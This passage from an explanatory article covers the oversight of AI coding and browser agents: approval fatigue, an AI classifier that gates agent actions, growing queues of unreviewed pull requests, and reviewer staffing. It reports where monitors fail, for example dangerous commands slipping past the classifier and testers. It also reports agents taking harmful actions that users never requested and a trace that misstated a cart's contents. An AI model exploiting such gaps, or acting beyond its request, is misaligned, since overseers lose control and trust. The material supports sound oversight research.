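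This is plausible, but the data could have other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start, and they may have preferred to let the agent run freely from the beginning. Not every interruption is a correction, either. Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also works best on short turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

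### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic used fault injection to measure how often people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect because only the displayed text had changed.

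The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
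| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If testers had also checked everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands, as two models often do. A person who saw only a handful of requests a day might catch more of the commands that the classifier missed, but the experiment didn't test that.

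The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, the gradual loss of attention from approving one request after another. But some of the drop may be due to testers who click without reading, since they reach their 50th request sooner.

It is uncertain how far the 13.6% applies to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer who could lose a database. But the planted commands were easier to recognize than many real dangers. Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions, compared the classifier with typical clicking rather than with careful review. In its earlier post, it wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. Simon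 Willison, a programmer who comments on AI tools, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

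### Twice as many changes to review

Approving fewer steps while an agent works can leave more for reviewers to check at the end. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, people using the mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. The people who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, but any real increase gives reviewers more changes to check.

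He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed such a queue at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, analyzing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limits on developers' use of its paid AI coding tools.

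Pull requests written per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Comparing each developer before and after adopting the tools, relative to coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46, so they attribute only part of the rise to AI. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

Since the company was growing too, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people acting as reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. There were about twice as many changes per reviewer, and the reviewing changed accordingly:

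| Share of pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have been able to read only a fairly fixed number of changes closely, so the extra changes got a quick approval or no human review.

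Reviews also took longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labeled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

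The company's overall merge delays fell after peaking in 2025 because more changes skipped review with comments from a person. At the peak, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge. Among changes that a person had reviewed with comments, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge, so reviewers had not caught up.

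### Why flat revert rates settle little

None of this visibly lowered quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but also more likely, by almost the same margin, to open a new feature.

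The merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because more lenient review would also keep it high. Reverts are better evidence, but developers revert a change only after noticing a problem, and He and colleagues warn that both measures miss undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. If quality did hold up, either the AI reviewers caught about as much as people had, or people hadn't been catching many of these errors. The second explanation is plausible, because half of all pull requests already got a silent approval before the surge. To decide between them, the company would have to plant defects and see who finds them.

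He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound on what an average company would see, because the company they studied had unlimited tool budgets, many new code repositories and a strong push for adoption. That bound applies only to the gain in output. The strain on reviewers could easily be worse at a company with the same output but fewer reviewers or no automated review.

Open-source projects give a broader but rougher view. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organizations and found that someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who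 run many agents at once. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before detectable AI use, so a large part of their gap isn't due to agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these, contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

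### What people see when they do look

More time would help reviewers less if the agent's errors were hard to see in the record of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, on an agent that works in a web browser. The agent shows a trace, a running record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

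In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. Working with the agent, they still got wrong one of nine pizza orders, five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the trace showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to part of the page, an omission that is even harder to see in a trace.

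The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable, so it seems that a sensible-looking process can lead people to accept a result without checking it.

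For the third study, the researchers built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of evaluating a review screen by asking reviewers how fast and how sure they feel.

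Developers also use shortcuts when reviewing code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result. To save effort, some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is risky when the agent wrote the tests, because they share its misreadings of the request. Some also assumed that the agent would do what its plan described, and so relied on approving the plan in place of later checks. The interviews show that some skilled users have these habits, but not how common the habits are.

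### How many reviewers?

If an agent makes *a* approval requests an hour and a person needs *m* minutes to judge each one, judging them takes up *am*/60 of that person's time.

If a coding agent makes 40 approval requests an hour, and a person needs 90 seconds to read each command and work out what it could affect, judging them all takes the full hour, so every agent needs a full-time reviewer. If the person just clicks, at five seconds a request, the 40 requests take a little over three minutes, and one person can handle 18 agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, which at this rate would mean 800 requests a week. Hardly anyone will spend 20 hours a week reading requests, so in practice people will click without reading them carefully.

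Reviewing finished changes requires fewer decisions than approving each step, but each decision takes longer. At the rates He and colleagues measured, ten developers went from 212 pull requests a month to 443. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, total review time grows from 53 hours a month to 111. A team whose reviewers can each spare 20 hours a month would then need six reviewers instead of three.

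Six is enough only on paper, because changes don't arrive evenly. For one reviewer with a queue of their own, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review as

*m* / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the available reviewing time that is already taken up. (It assumes that changes arrive at random and that reviews vary widely in length.) A reviewer who is busy 45% of the time finishes a 15-minute review 27 minutes after the change arrives, on average. Doubling the load to 90% raises this to 150 minutes. The six reviewers would be busy 92% of the time and take more than three hours of reviewing time per change. To keep the average to one hour, reviewers can be busy no more than 75% of the time, which takes eight people.

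When ρ reaches 1, the queue grows without limit unless somebody starts skipping work, as happened at He's company.

### Asking only about what can't be undone

The most direct remedy is to ask for approval only before actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email to a customer. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgments from limited context, so the figure is rough. If the same share applied to the 800 weekly requests, a person would need to review about six, which would take about ten minutes of careful reading.

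Auto mode similarly sorts actions into three tiers. Claude Code may always take actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files. It may also edit files inside the project without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits using version control, which stores earlier copies of the code. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands and anything outside the project.

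The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive argument can't sway it. It works in two stages. A quick first pass decides with a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags get a second, slower judgment, in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on harmless and dangerous actions from real use:

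| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the share of dangerous actions that get through more than doubles, to 17%. Every gate involves this tradeoff, and Anthropic chose fewer interruptions. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 27%.

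In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't clearly allow the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. A better list of dangerous commands wouldn't prevent these misjudgments.

When an action is blocked, the run continues: the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to only a single retry.

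Auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task before the hand-off, while it can still compare the task with the user's request, and may refuse it. It checks again when the results come back, but then it only adds a warning.

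Tiers don't catch mistakes in steps that are harmless and easy to undo, but such mistakes can do lasting harm if nobody notices them. This matters more for a report than for a deleted database. No tier would stop the researcher in the bus report from misreading "cost", because every search and note is harmless and easy to undo. The plan still needs to be checked and the result reviewed.

Operators may also find it hard to learn where a product stops to ask for approval. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that checkpoints belong before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. They examined 63 research papers and technical documents about agents. Of these, 40 clearly described how the agent used its tools, but only 6 clearly described where its checkpoints were. Some systems may have controls that the documents don't mention.

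Companies could use the same principle to limit how many finished changes people review. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. A corrected spelling mistake in a help page could need only an automatic check, while a change that deletes customers' records would wait for a reviewer. Their data can't show which changes need a reviewer, because the company didn't assign changes to the two routes at random.

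### Batches, planted errors and limits on load

Approving actions in batches reduces the time a reviewer loses to interruptions. If a reviewer needs two minutes to refocus after each interruption and 30 seconds to make each decision, 12 separate approvals take 30 minutes and one batch of 12 takes 8. Batching suits actions that the system can hold back while the agent continues working.

Large batches also have drawbacks. A pull request is a batch of many small steps, and half of the pull requests at He's company were approved without comment. The participants who supervised the browser agent found long traces tedious to revisit. None of these studies compared batches of different sizes, so an operator would have to find a workable size by experiment.

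Such an experiment should use planted errors. To test single approvals, an operator can copy Anthropic's method and change only the displayed text. To test reviews of finished changes, the operator has to plant the defects in copies that nobody can merge by accident. The operator should also record false alarms, which Anthropic did not publish for its testers.

The sample needs more than a handful of planted errors, but it doesn't have to be enormous. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin is about 9 points. Spreading the errors over the day would also show whether reviewers' attention drops after lunch or after the 50th request.

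The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which is a reason to limit how much each person reviews. But a limit alone would do little, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions would have to be combined with fewer, more important requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue and adding deliberate pauses where a decision matters. They base these proposals on decades of research into automation but don't test them on agents. They also describe how people who only supervise gradually lose practice at the work itself and become worse at recognizing when an agent has done it badly. Limiting reviewers' hours wouldn't prevent this loss of skill, which is a reason to have them keep writing some code themselves.

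A team that limits its reviewers' workload also has to limit how many changes its agents send them. Six reviewers with 20 hours a month each can spend 15 minutes on each of 480 changes. If the agents produce 600 that month, the other 120 should wait or go to an automatic check that the team has chosen for that kind of change and tested with planted defects.
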